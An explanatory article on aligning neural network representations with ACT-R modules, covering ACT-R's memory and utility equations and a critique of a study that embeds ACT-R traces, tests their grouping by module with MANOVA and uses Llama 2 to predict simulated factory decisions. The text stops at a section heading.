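# Aligning neural network representations with the modules of cognitive architectures such as ACT-R

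## ACT-R, network embeddings and three ways to connect them

A cognitive architecture is a computer-implemented theory of the fixed parts of the mind. It specifies which memories a mind has, how information moves between them and how long each step takes. Researchers add the knowledge a task needs, such as the rules of a game or the layout of a car's controls, and run the result as a model of a person doing that task. Psychologists use ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) more than any other architecture, according to Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*. The psychologist John Anderson developed it from a 1973 model of human memory, and Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, count more than 1,100 publications on it.

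Neural networks, including large language models, work with vectors, long lists of numbers that nobody labels in advance. Several research groups have tried to match these vectors to the modules of an architecture like ACT-R, partly in the hope of making a network's reasoning easier to read. Their attempts can support three different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next. The first is that vectors can be sorted by the module they came from, the second is that a network contains the information a module holds, and the third and most ambitious is that a network computes the way the module does.

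### Modules, buffers and the 50-millisecond cycle

ACT-R divides the mind into modules. A visual module identifies objects, a manual module moves the hands, a declarative module stores facts, and a procedural module stores skills. A goal module keeps track of what the person is trying to do, and an imaginal module holds partial results. No module has access to the inside of another. Each module's current content is available through a buffer, which holds one item. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) compares this to ordinary awareness, in which people notice the object they are attending to and the fact they have just recalled, but very little else of what their visual system or long-term memory is doing.

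A buffer holds a chunk, a set of named slots with values. Skills are productions, which are if-then rules. The "if" side tests the chunks in the buffers, and the "then" side changes a buffer or sends a request to a module. *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2014) gives an example from rock, paper, scissors. The goal buffer holds a chunk of type *game* with the slots *me*, *opponent* and *result*. If *me* is rock and *opponent* is scissors, the production writes *win* into *result*.

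In each cycle, the procedural module compares all its productions with the buffers, selects one that matches, and fires it 50 milliseconds later. It selects no other production in the meantime. If the production sends a request to another module, the procedural module can select another production while that module works, so a simulated person can recall a name and move a finger at the same time.

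A *trace* is the time-stamped log of a run. In one trace from the *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005), the model has to recognise a sentence about a lawyer in a store. A production that requests the matching fact from memory fires at 0.570 seconds, so the procedural module must have selected it at 0.520. The fact arrives in its buffer at 0.824. A second production matches at once, fires at 0.874 and requests a key press, which the simulated keyboard registers at 1.084. Of the 564 milliseconds between the first selection and the registered key press, the two productions take 100, memory retrieval 254 and the key press 210.

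The one-at-a-time rule is a claim about people, and psychologists dispute it. Anderson and colleagues discuss an experiment by Schumacher and others in which people practised two simple tasks, naming the pitch of a tone aloud and pressing a key for the position of a shape. The tasks took 445 and 279 milliseconds on average when done alone, and 456 and 283 when done together. The ACT-R model of the experiment predicts almost no interference even with a serial bottleneck, because hearing a tone takes longer than seeing a position, so the two tasks need the procedural module at different moments. Later studies disagree about the rule, and Anderson and colleagues concede that ACT-R may need direct links between modules that bypass the productions.

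### What the Common Model adds

ACT-R is one architecture among dozens, so a match between a network and ACT-R might reflect some quirk of ACT-R. The Common Model of Cognition, which John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed in 2017, describes what ACT-R, its main rival Soar and similar systems have in common. It has five parts: perception, action, working memory, declarative memory and procedural memory. Most of the other parts interact through working memory. Declarative and procedural memory are both long-term, and they hold symbolic structures with numbers attached. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) counts sixteen further assumptions about how the parts work. The model is deliberately abstract and incomplete because it includes only what its community considers necessary for humanlike cognition.

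The architectures agree less than the diagram suggests. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of buffers with one chunk each, whereas Soar's is a graph that can grow without limit. The architectures also differ on whether the basic unit of skill is one rule or a bundle of them, although both select a single deliberate action about every 50 milliseconds. Emotion and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) are not in the Common Model yet. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add metacognition, but it has not won general agreement. There is therefore a broad consensus about what it means to label part of a network "declarative memory", but not about what it means to label a part "metacognition".

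Laird also distinguishes data from the quantities attached to them. The data are the contents of buffers and memories, which productions can test. The architecture itself maintains the quantities, mainly the availability of each chunk and the value of each production. Productions cannot read these quantities, and a model can only infer them indirectly, for instance from a slow retrieval. Researchers looking for an ACT-R variable in a network may therefore be looking for either a symbol, such as *opponent = scissors*, or a continuously varying number. The equations below describe how these numbers behave.

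### The equations

**Memory.** ACT-R activation is a number saying how available a chunk is for retrieval. (It has nothing to do with the activations of a neural network, which are simply the outputs of its units.) One component, the base level, depends on past use:

$$B_i = \ln \sum_{j} t_j^{-d}$$

Here $t_j$ is the time since the *j*th use of chunk *i*, and $d$ is a decay rate, by convention 0.5. Suppose a person used a fact 1, 4 and 9 seconds ago. The three terms are 1, 0.5 and 0.33, which sum to 1.83, and the logarithm of that sum is about 0.61. After ten more seconds without use, the base level drops to about −0.23. Anderson and colleagues derive the formula from a study of how often things recur in people's surroundings. The chance of needing an item again fell with time and rose with frequency as the formula describes, so the base level approximates the log odds that the item will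 be needed.

The other component comes from the current context:

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$$

In ACT-R, each element *j* in the goal sends activation to the chunks that contain it. $W_j$ is the attention that element receives, usually $1/n$ for *n* elements, and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of its link to chunk *i*. An element's *fan* is the number of facts that involve it. Elements with a larger fan have weaker links because they are less useful for identifying which fact is wanted:

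$$S_{ji} = S - \ln(\mathrm{fan}_j)$$

Here *S* is the strength of a link from an element with a fan of one. In the tutorial's trace, *lawyer* and *store* each have weight 0.5 and link strength 0.907, so the fact receives a total of 0.907 from them.

ACT-R adds random noise to these values. A chunk whose value falls below a threshold is not available at all, and when several chunks fit a request, the highest noisy value wins. The chance that chunk *i* wins is close to a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities:

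$$P(i) = \frac{e^{A_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A_j/\tau}}$$

A larger $\tau$ means more noise and makes the odds of retrieving each chunk more even. It equals $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise parameter *s*, which modellers typically set to about 0.4. At that value, a chunk with activation 0.61 is retrieved instead of one with activation 0 about three times in four.

Retrieval time falls exponentially as ACT-R activation rises:

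$$T_i = F e^{-f A_i}$$

*Parsing Model and a Rational Theory of Memory* gives 1 as the default for both the latency factor *F* and the exponent *f*. With these values, the fact from the example above would take 0.55 seconds to retrieve, and 1.25 seconds after the ten idle seconds. Many presentations leave out *f*, and modellers usually estimate *F* separately for each task.

In an experiment by Pirolli and Anderson, participants spent ten days learning to recognise sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Some people and places appeared in one sentence (a fan of one) and others in three (a fan of three). Anderson and colleagues modelled the results in ACT-R with weights of one third. With these weights, tripling the fan of both person and place lowers activation by $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 3$, or 0.73, which should roughly double the retrieval part of the response time. The predicted and observed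 times correlated at 0.986, which does not depend on the two parameters they fitted.

That is a good result, but correlation is a lenient test of a model. Stocco and colleagues examined 15 recent ACT-R journal papers and found that none used likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under a model and is standard in neighbouring fields. They warn that fitting nonlinear equations like these by minimising error can give unrepresentative parameter values. The shape of the memory equations has more support than any particular parameter values, so a comparison with a network should rest on the shape.

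**Skill.** Each production has a utility, a learned value that decides which of several matching productions fires. After the *n*th application of production *i*, the current version of the theory updates it by

$$U_i^{\text{new}} = U_i^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,[R_i - U_i^{\text{old}}]$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and $R_i$ is the reward minus the time that passed between selecting the production and receiving the reward. A production that starts at 0 and twice earns an effective reward of 10 moves to 2 and then to 3.6 if $\alpha$ is 0.2. It keeps closing a fifth of the remaining gap, so the utility settles near the average reward. Productions that fired long before the reward get less credit.

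Two papers in this area misprint the bracketed expression. *Cognitive LLMs* (Wu, Oltramari and colleagues, 2024) has a plus sign instead of a minus, and Stocco and colleagues reverse the two terms. With either error, the utility would move away from the average reward instead of approaching it. Gall and Frühwirth give the correct form.

Choice among matching productions follows the same kind of softmax as choice among chunks, with utilities in place of ACT-R activations:

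$$P(i) = \frac{e^{U_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{U_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the noise in the utilities, which Anderson and colleagues set to about 0.5. Two productions with utilities of 2 and 1 would then fire 88% and 12% of the time.

### Vectors in a neural network

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. Training adjusts the embeddings so that the network predicts text well, and as a by-product, words with similar uses get embeddings that point in similar directions. Software can also produce a single embedding for a whole sentence or a line in a log file.

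The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adjusts every token's vector, and the vector at a given layer and token is a hidden state. Two operations do the adjusting. One transforms each vector on its own. The other, attention, lets a token draw on the tokens before it. From each vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are themselves vectors. It compares the current token's query *q* with the key $k_j$ of each available token, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions:

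$$w_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m}}}{\sum_l e^{q \cdot k_l/\sqrt{m}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

where *m* is the length of the key vectors. A layer contains many such attention heads side by side.

This design has no dedicated place for goals, facts or rules. If a network learns to track a goal, it does so somewhere in its hidden states, possibly across thousands of coordinates and several layers. In ACT-R, by contrast, a researcher can stop a run at any moment, read off the goal, the retrieved fact and the production about to fire, and trace the answer back through every earlier step. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason to combine the two, since an architecture can explain behaviour as well as simulate it. ACT-R is weak where a language model is strong, because it takes no natural language as input and someone has to write a new set of productions for each task.

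ACT-R offers people who interpret neural networks a ready-made list of hypotheses. "The model holds one goal at a time" and "recall gets worse as the number of facts per cue grows" are much easier to test than "the model is reasoning". But ACT-R is a theory of people, and a network trained on human writing might reproduce human answers through a mechanism that looks nothing like a buffer or a production. A good fit to behaviour would therefore not show that the network works the way ACT-R describes.

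### Three kinds of connection

**A network embeds the architecture's trace.** Researchers run an ACT-R model and use a network to turn the log of what each module did into vectors. Wu and colleagues do this with a model of manufacturing decisions and feed the vectors to a language model. The natural test is whether vectors from the same module lie close together. A positive result supports the sorting claim but little else, because ACT-R produced the trace. The network could also group trace lines by wording alone, since they often include the module's name (several lines in the tutorial's log begin "Module :MOTOR").

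Oltramari (2023), a co-author of that paper, argued in *Enabling High-Level Machine Reasoning with Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems* that feeding a network vectors made from stored knowledge gives it no information about the reasoning needed to use that knowledge. Oltramari was discussing embeddings of knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts, but the objection also applies here. Although a trace is better material because it records the steps of a decision, it is not a mechanism for taking those steps. Whether the language model learns such a mechanism is a separate empirical question.

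**A network's embeddings go inside a module.** ACT-R still controls the model, and the network supplies some of its contents. A modeller might give each chunk an embedding and use the similarity between embeddings in place of the link strengths $S_{ji}$, which are otherwise set by hand or by counting. Oltramari proposes a broader role for neural networks, which would process raw sights and sounds and pass the results to ACT-R's buffers. *Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition* (West, Eckler and colleagues, 2023) redesigns the modules themselves. Generative networks deposit predictions, as vectors, in a shared "middle memory". Each vector has an activation based on recency, frequency and context, much as a chunk does in ACT-R, and small sets of productions in each module determine what reaches working memory. The framework is theoretical, and is motivated by the Common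 Model's lack of a method for interpreting what goes on inside a network at the level of thoughts and choices.

If such a hybrid matches human data, the embeddings must contain information that the module can use, such as which words people associate. This supports the claim about information. The hybrid also computes as the module does, but only because a programmer wrote the module's equations into it. The network that produced the embeddings may not compute this way.

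**Researchers look for module-like variables in a network's hidden states.** Of the three approaches, only this one can provide direct evidence about how a network reasons. Researchers choose a module variable, a quantity that an ACT-R model specifies at each step, and test whether the hidden states track it. They usually do this with a probe, a simple model trained to read the variable from the hidden states. Neuroscientists have similarly tested whether activity in particular brain regions tracks ACT-R's buffers.

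When a text mentions a fact several times, a probe that accurately recovers the fact's base level from the hidden states shows that the information is there. But base level depends only on when the mentions occurred, and a language model has to represent word order anyway, so the probe might be calculating base level from positions that the network stores for other purposes. To test whether the network computes base level, researchers have to intervene. In an interchange intervention, they can take part of the hidden state from a text that mentions the fact recently, put it into a run on a text that mentions it long ago, and check whether the network's recall improves as the equation predicts. One successful swap would show that something tied to recency affects recall. Researchers would need many swaps at different delays to show that the influence falls off as a power of time and that repeated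 mentions add up inside the logarithm.

Such a search also depends on which version of ACT-R the researchers use. In the 2004 version, the utility of a production was $PG - C$, where $P$ is the estimated probability of reaching the goal, $G$ is the value of the goal and $C$ is the expected cost. The later version replaced this with the running average of rewards given above. Someone looking for "utility" in a language model would need to find separate estimates of success and cost under the 2004 version, but a single number under the later one.

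## Embedding ACT-R traces and testing whether they group by module

Wu and colleagues described their method for turning ACT-R traces into vectors in a 2024 paper. Wu, Oltramari and colleagues presented it in *LLM-ACTR* at a 2025 symposium, and Wu and colleagues published a revised version of the 2024 paper in a journal that same year. All three versions report the same single test of the vectors, with the same result. Vectors from different parts of ACT-R are almost completely separated, with a Wilks' lambda (a measure of how much groups overlap) of 0.0004 on a scale from 0 (complete separation) to 1 (none). This separation is real, but a keyword search would separate the lines of the published trace even better, so the result gives little reason to think the vectors capture anything beyond the wording of the log.

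### A simulated plant manager

The project came out of an internship at Bosch, and its task is based on Bosch's factories. A production line has two sections that can introduce defects. Pre-assembly takes 40 seconds and assembly takes 44. Overall equipment effectiveness, a measure of how well a section uses its production time, is 88% for pre-assembly and 80.1% for assembly. A manager has to cut the total time by 4 seconds by speeding up one section, and wants to choose the one where speeding it up will add fewer defects. Going faster also raises staffing costs.

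VSM-ACTR, the ACT-R model that makes this choice, is named after the value stream map, a flowchart that factories use to track a production line. *VSM-ACT-R* (2024) introduced the model, and *VSM-ACTR 2* (Wu, Oltramari and Ritter, 2025) presents a later version that also evaluates its own strategy. It has 18 productions and can decide in three ways. At the novice level, it chooses by intuition. At the intermediate level, it uses cycle time and equipment effectiveness but not how they interact. At the expert level, it calculates the expected rise in defects for each section and chooses the section with the smaller rise.

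The 2024 paper includes a 116-line trace of three consecutive decisions. In the first, the model acts as a novice. Five productions fire in 0.25 seconds, and the model prints the message "assembly is always a good place to reduce time!" It then checks the effect on staffing costs, finds it unfavourable and receives a reward of −2. In the second decision, it acts as an intermediate, takes half a second and picks assembly again. In the third, it acts as an expert. It estimates a rise in defects of 0.232 for pre-assembly and 0.289 for assembly, chooses pre-assembly, passes the cost check and receives a reward of 6.

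Each reward changes the utilities of the productions that led to it. DECIDE-BRUTE, which selects the novice strategy, begins with a utility of 3.0. The model selected it 0.2 seconds before the reward arrived, so the effective reward is −2.2. With a learning rate of 0.2, the new utility is

$$3.0 + 0.2 \times (-2.2 - 3.0) = 3.0 - 1.04 = 1.96$$

which is the value in the trace. With the misprinted plus sign of the 2024 paper, the same penalty would *raise* the utility to 3.16. Most productions in the trace start at 0, where the sign makes no difference, so this is one of the few updates that expose the misprint. Both 2025 versions have the minus. All three papers attribute the fall to a penalty of −2.25 on a production named NAIVE-CHOICE. The trace contains no production of that name, and −2.25 is the effective reward of a different one, CHOOSE-STRATEGY.

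DECIDE-BRUTE, which selects the novice strategy, still has a utility of 1.96 after its penalty, while the productions that select the other two strategies have 0. With a noise parameter *s* of 0.5, $\tau$ in the softmax is $0.5\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, and the novice strategy should win the next decision about 89% of the time. But it loses the next two decisions, so presumably either VSM-ACTR's choices are much noisier than that or something other than utility helps to pick the strategy.

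To check that the model learns, Wu and colleagues coded its strategies as 0, 1 and 2. Over 2,012 simulated decisions, the average code rose by 0.086 per trial. The spread between simulated managers peaked around the third trial and then shrank. They describe this as human-like learning, but the reward scheme makes some rise in the average almost inevitable. In the trace, the novice and intermediate decisions get the same result on the cost check (−0.02), but the novice decision earns −2 and the intermediate one earns 0, because the reward depends on the strategy as well as the outcome. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model still needs more detailed human data. Vectors made from VSM-ACTR's traces can preserve the model's behavior, but that behavior may not match how plant managers behave.

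### From a log to points on a plot

The simplest way to give such a log to a neural network is to keep only the outcomes. Wu and colleagues do this in part of their work, coding each decision as 0 for pre-assembly or 1 for assembly. These codes are convenient targets for training a language model, but they omit nearly everything that led to the decision.

To keep the rest, Wu and colleagues pass the full trace, line by line, through a sentence transformer, a neural network that gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. Developers train such networks on ordinary text, and the three papers describe no further training on ACT-R traces.

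A sentence embedding typically has several hundred coordinates, so the next step is to compress it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. If $v_k$ is the variance along the *k*th direction, Wu and colleagues keep the smallest number *N* of directions for which

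$$\frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_N}{\text{total variance}} \ge 0.70$$

For instance, if the first three directions had 45%, 20% and 10% of the variance, they would keep all three. This step discards up to 30% of the variation between lines. The discarded part may be important, because PCA keeps whatever varies most, and a small numerical difference between two log lines may matter a great deal to a decision.

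Each line is now a short vector. Wu and colleagues join the vectors from each run end to end for use in a language model, and pad the result to a common length because runs vary in their number of lines. To see what the vectors preserve, they plot the first two components for one trial and colour the points by five labels: procedural memory, imaginal memory, goal knowledge, utility updating and decision-making. They then test statistically whether points with different labels occupy different regions.

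### How MANOVA compares groups

The test is a multivariate analysis of variance, or MANOVA. Its null hypothesis is that all the groups have the same average position.

With a single coordinate per line the idea is simple. The total variation around the overall mean splits into two parts, the distance of the group means from the overall mean and the distance of individual lines from their own group's mean. If most of the variation is between groups, the labels are informative. With several coordinates, each part becomes a matrix:

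$$H = \sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})^{\top}, \qquad E = \sum_g \sum_i (x_{gi} - \bar{x}_g)(x_{gi} - \bar{x}_g)^{\top}$$

Here $x_{gi}$ is the vector of line *i* in group *g*, $n_g$ is the number of lines in that group, $\bar{x}_g$ is the group's mean and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of all lines. *H* is the between-group matrix and *E* is the within-group matrix. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for MANOVA tests in General MANOVA* explains that the diagonal of *H* contains the ordinary between-group sum of squares for each coordinate. The off-diagonal entries of both matrices record how the coordinates vary together.

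The eigenvalues $\ell_1 \ge \ell_2 \ge \dots$ of the matrix $E^{-1}H$ summarise the separation between groups. The largest, $\ell_1$, is the highest ratio of between-group to within-group variation in any direction. A ratio of 1 means that half the variation in that direction is between groups, and a ratio of 49 means that 98% is. The number of eigenvalues above zero cannot exceed the number of coordinates or the number of groups minus one, so five labels on a two-dimensional plot give at most two.

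Statisticians combine the eigenvalues in four standard ways. The table shows the formulas with three sets of values. The first set comes from an example in SAS's *Multivariate Tests*, where the groups hardly differ and the p-values lie between 0.41 and 0.63. The other two come from invented cases, both with a Wilks' lambda of 0.0004.

| Statistic | Formula | SAS example | 98% between groups on each of two axes | 99.96% on one axis, none on the other |
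|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilks' lambda | $\lvert E\rvert / \lvert H+E\rvert = \prod 1/(1+\ell_i)$ | 0.60 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Pillai's trace | $\sum \ell_i/(1+\ell_i)$ | 0.45 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| Hotelling-Lawley trace | $\sum \ell_i$ | 0.58 | 98 | 2,499 |
| Roy's greatest root | $\ell_1$ | 0.36 | 49 | 2,499 |

Wilks' lambda is a product of the shares of variation that remain within groups, so small values mean strong separation. Pillai's trace adds up the shares that lie between groups. The Hotelling-Lawley trace adds up the ratios of between-group to within-group variation, and Roy's root keeps only the largest ratio. According to Stata's manual, the first three statistics, but not Roy's root, become equivalent in large samples. NCSS's *Multivariate Analysis of Variance MANOVA* recommends Pillai's trace when the data violate the test's assumptions, and notes that the others are often more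 powerful when one direction accounts for most of the separation.

Wu and colleagues found all four test statistics significant, but they count as one finding because they test the same null hypothesis and come from the same eigenvalues.

### How much separation 0.0004 represents

On a plot with two uncorrelated axes, lambda is the within-group share of the first axis times the within-group share of the second. If 98% of the variance on each axis lies between groups, the within-group share is 1/50 on each, and

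$$\Lambda = \left(\tfrac{1}{50}\right)^2 = 0.0004$$

The points would form tight clusters with wide gaps between them, which chance could not plausibly produce. Randomly assigning five labels to 116 independent lines would give an average lambda of about 0.93 on two axes.

But lambda is a product, so it can also be 0.0004 when the labels explain almost everything on one axis and nothing on the other, as in the last column of the table. One large gap, for example between lines that begin with a module's name and lines that do not, can make lambda this small even if several of the five labels overlap. Pillai's trace would distinguish the two cases, because it would be 1.96 if the labels explained almost everything on both axes and 1.00 if they did so on only one. Wu and colleagues calculated Pillai's trace but give a numerical value only for lambda.

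The number of components also matters, because five groups can differ in up to four independent directions. If the test used four or more components and the groups were equally separated in all four directions, only 86% of the variance in each direction would need to lie between groups to reach 0.0004. That is still strong separation, but weaker than the two-axis calculation requires.

The last column of the table shows why Wu and colleagues cannot conclude from lambda, as they do in their papers, that the labels explain nearly all the variance in the reduced vectors. Lambda also doesn't weight components by their importance in the embedding. Stretching one axis tenfold multiplies $\lvert E\rvert$ and $\lvert H+E\rvert$ by the same factor, so lambda does not change, and a gap on a minor component counts as much as a gap on the main one. In addition, the reduced vectors are only guaranteed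 to contain 70% of the original variance.

### What the lines have in common besides their module

The more serious difficulty is in the text of the trace. Sorting its 116 lines by the plain meaning of the five labels gives this count:

| Label | Lines | Wording that identifies them |
|---|---|---|
| Goal knowledge | 1 | GOAL |
| Imaginal memory | 5 | IMAGINAL |
| Procedural memory | 22 | PROCEDURAL |
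| Utility updating | 69 | "utility" or "U(n" |
| Decision-making | 19 | none of these; a number or a message written by the modeller |

The wording of every line identifies its label. A simple program could record whether each line contains each of the first four markers. Lines with the same label would then have identical vectors, so the within-group variation would be zero and lambda would be 0. The program would therefore score better than the neural network on the measure that Wu and colleagues use to judge how well a representation captures ACT-R's cognitive processes.

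The lines also vary little. All 22 procedural lines consist of a time, the words PROCEDURAL PRODUCTION-FIRED and the name of a production. The five imaginal lines are identical except for the time. The goal module appears only once, at the start, so it would be a single point on a plot of this trace, with no within-group variation. Any encoder that gives similar vectors to similar strings would produce tight clusters from these lines.

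This test cannot distinguish a network that recognises a type of mental operation from one that recognises a repeated phrase. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, but it is not proven. Sentence transformers also respond to meaning, and this one may encode some of what "procedural" means.

A more modest version of Wu and colleagues' claim is better supported, namely that the labels survive aggressive compression. PCA does not use the labels, so it could have kept directions that mix them up, such as the time of each line or the names of the productions. It did not, which is useful for anyone who wants to feed a long log to a language model in compressed form. In the journal version, Wu and colleagues say that their insights are limited for now to the observation that knowledge from a cognitive model can be preserved in an embedding space and could be learned by language models,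 and that language models' embeddings can be trained to predict human-like decisions. The first part is reasonable if "knowledge" means the type of each step.

The same article also makes a stronger claim, that a neural network can learn the semantics of both the symbolic and the subsymbolic parts of a cognitive model. "Subsymbolic" refers to ACT-R's quantities, such as utilities. MANOVA on the labels cannot support this claim. Showing that the vectors preserve utilities would require recovering the utilities from them, and checking, for instance, that the vector for the DECIDE-BRUTE update yields 1.96 and not 3.16. A very small lambda is, if anything, a reason to doubt the claim. If 98% of the variance on an axis distinguishes types of line, the remaining 2% has to contain every difference within a type, including which production fired and what its utility became. Even tiny differences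 could still be decodable, because these vectors contain no random noise. A simple regression could test whether the utilities are recoverable, and would be more informative than the test in the papers.

### Labels that are not modules

Only three of the five labels name a module or its contents. Utility updating is a learning process that belongs to procedural memory, so a test of grouping by *module* should merge those lines with the procedural ones. The merged group would contain two very different kinds of text: short announcements that a production fired, and blocks of arithmetic. If the vectors reflected modules, these two kinds should lie closer to each other than to the imaginal lines. This would be easy to check in the existing data.

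"Decision-making" is not a module either. In the published trace, the lines left over for this label are messages that the modeller told the productions to print, such as "this is the end of one decision making", and the results of calculations, such as 0.4836186. ACT-R produced these lines during a decision, but they do not come from any part of the architecture that makes decisions. The procedural module chooses between actions.

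Declarative memory is missing from the five, although it is one of the central modules in ACT-R and the one with the most detailed equations. Wu and colleagues explain that the expert strategy retrieves its figures from declarative chunks, but the trace has no line from the declarative module. Eleven productions at 50 milliseconds each and four imaginal buffer updates at 200 milliseconds each account for all 1.35 seconds of the expert decision. Either retrieval takes no time in this model, or it overlaps with other steps and the log omits it. In both cases, the test cannot show how the vectors represent memory retrieval.

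Wu and colleagues also describe the traces as showing metacognition, because VSM-ACTR evaluates its strategy after each decision. In the log, this evaluation consists of the cost check and the utility updates that follow. Whether those steps count as metacognition is a question about the ACT-R model, and the answer doesn't change the text that the sentence transformer receives.

### Why the p-values mean little

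The lines of a trace violate MANOVA's assumption that observations are independent, because each line follows from the state that earlier lines created, and many lines are nearly identical.

Suppose that 116 lines in five groups gave a lambda of 0.95 on two axes, a weaker result than the published one. The standard F approximation would yield a p-value of about 0.68, which is no sign of grouping. If each line appeared ten times instead of once, *H* and *E* would both grow tenfold and lambda would stay at 0.95, but the p-value would fall below one in a million, even though the copies add no information. Repeated phrases in a long log lower the p-value in much the same way, and adding more lines from the same run lowers it further.

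The independent unit is the run. According to the internship slides, Wu and colleagues simulated four managers on each of 32 problem sets, for a total of 128 runs of about 16 decisions each. (The journal version reports running the model 2,012 times, but that figure matches the number of decisions, and the 2024 paper uses it that way.) The plot shows a single trial, and the papers do not state how many lines or runs went into the MANOVA. Lambda is so small that the grouping would very likely survive a correct analysis, since the same phrases recur in every run. But the published p-values depend at least as much on the length of the log as on the strength of the evidence.

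### Controls that would separate the readings

The first control to try is removing the module names. In this log, removing IMAGINAL and the phrase that follows it leaves only a time, such as 0.600, from which no encoder could work out what happened. Procedural lines keep the name of a production, and utility lines keep some numbers. A fair control therefore needs a log that also records what each buffer contained. An imaginal line might then describe a chunk whose slot for the weight of pre-assembly has the value 0.48, and a goal line might describe the target of saving 4 seconds. If lines from the same module still grouped together without their names, their content would have to be part of the explanation.

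Researchers should put simple word counts through the same PCA and MANOVA as a baseline. On the original log, the counts will separate the labels almost perfectly, which can only show that the test is too easy. The baseline becomes informative once the names are removed, because if the sentence transformer then separates the modules and the word counts do not, vocabulary alone does not explain the transformer's result.

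Paraphrasing the log is a harder test of the same point. Someone could rewrite it in ordinary English, so that "PRODUCTION-FIRED DECIDE-BRUTE" becomes "the manager settles for a quick guess" in one place and "no time for analysis, go with instinct" in another. Using one fixed paraphrase per module would reintroduce the confound, so the wording has to vary within each module and different modules have to share vocabulary. A sharper test keeps the original format but swaps the module names, so that a line about storing a partial result begins with PROCEDURAL and a line about a rule firing begins with IMAGINAL. The vectors would then move to the wrong cluster if they depend on the name, but stay where they were if they depend on the described operation.

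A permutation test can replace the faulty p-values. Researchers can treat all the lines with one label in one run as a block, and shuffle the five labels among the five blocks of each run. Shuffling labels across individual lines, as is usual, would break up the repeated phrases and make almost any real log look significant. After each shuffle, researchers recompute lambda and count how often it is as small as the real one. A low count means that a given label occupies the same region in different runs. The test can't produce a significant result with only one run, because exchanging the names of the five clusters leaves lambda unchanged. Two runs allow 120 distinct arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, and a few runs are enough for a convincing result. However, the test can't rule out wording as the cause of the grouping, since a phrase that recurs in every run could also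 produce a low count.

The remaining question is whether the grouping extends to new material. Here the researcher fits the PCA directions and the centre of each group on some runs, then assigns lines from other runs to the nearest centre. The split has to be between whole runs. A random split of lines would put one copy of a repeated phrase in the training set and another in the test set, and the result would be near-perfect for no interesting reason. (Probes trained on a language model's hidden states face the same problem and need similar precautions.)

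Held-out runs of VSM-ACTR still share its 18 productions and all its messages, so a different task is a better test. The tutorial model that recognises a sentence about a lawyer in a store would be a good candidate. Its trace includes memory retrievals and key presses, but its productions have different names and its content is unrelated to factories. A researcher could fit the groups on factory traces that record buffer contents but no module names, then apply them to the lawyer trace in the same format. If the lawyer model's goal lines landed near the factory model's goal lines, the vectors would capture something about goals that the two unrelated tasks have in common. If they landed near whichever factory lines used similar words, the grouping in the published plot would most likely reflect vocabulary.

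## Adding ACT-R traces to a language model

Trace vectors could help a language model predict the ACT-R model's decisions even if they mostly reflect the wording of a log. Wu and colleagues tested such predictions in four experiments with Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Trace vectors made almost no difference in the two experiments that used them. The other two used only the ACT-R model's decisions. In one, a fine-tuned Llama predicted 66% correctly, but it may have learned little more than which answer is more common.

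The project used simulated decisions because human ones are expensive to collect. In slides for an April 2025 talk, Wu and colleagues contrast their approach with Centaur, a language model trained on data from 60,092 people in 160 experiments.

### Predicting choices from the last hidden state

In the first experiment, Wu and colleagues turned each simulated decision into a prompt containing the cycle time and equipment effectiveness of the two factory sections and the question of which one to speed up. They ran the prompt through an unchanged 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and saved the last layer's hidden state. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from this state whether VSM-ACTR, the ACT-R model, had chosen pre-assembly or assembly. Its accuracy on held-out decisions was 0.64.

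In a harder version, the regression had to predict both the choice and the strategy behind it (novice, intermediate or expert), which makes six possible answers. Accuracy fell to 0.42.

The experiments also measure negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the actual answer in case *i*. Lower is better. A coin toss between two answers scores $\ln 2$, or 0.693, and a uniform guess among six scores 1.79. The regression scored 0.63 on the choice alone (the text of the paper has 0.65) and 1.18 on choice plus strategy.

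Wu and colleagues conclude that Llama's hidden states capture the overall structure of learning but capture complex reasons for decisions poorly. A simpler explanation for the second finding is that no network could reliably work out VSM-ACTR's strategy from the prompt, however well it represented decisions. VSM-ACTR selects its strategy by utilities, which depend on the rewards it has received so far. The prompt describes the three strategies but doesn't include the earlier rewards or the number of decisions already made.

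The same omission limits accuracy on the simpler task. The 2,012 decisions come from 32 problem sets. If each set fixes the four numbers in the prompt, there are only 32 different prompts, and the regression must make the same prediction for all of the roughly 63 decisions that share a prompt. But VSM-ACTR changes its decisions as it learns. In the published trace, it chooses assembly twice and then pre-assembly, apparently for the same problem. A predictor that receives only the prompt can get at most two of those three decisions right.

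### Joining the trace to the hidden state

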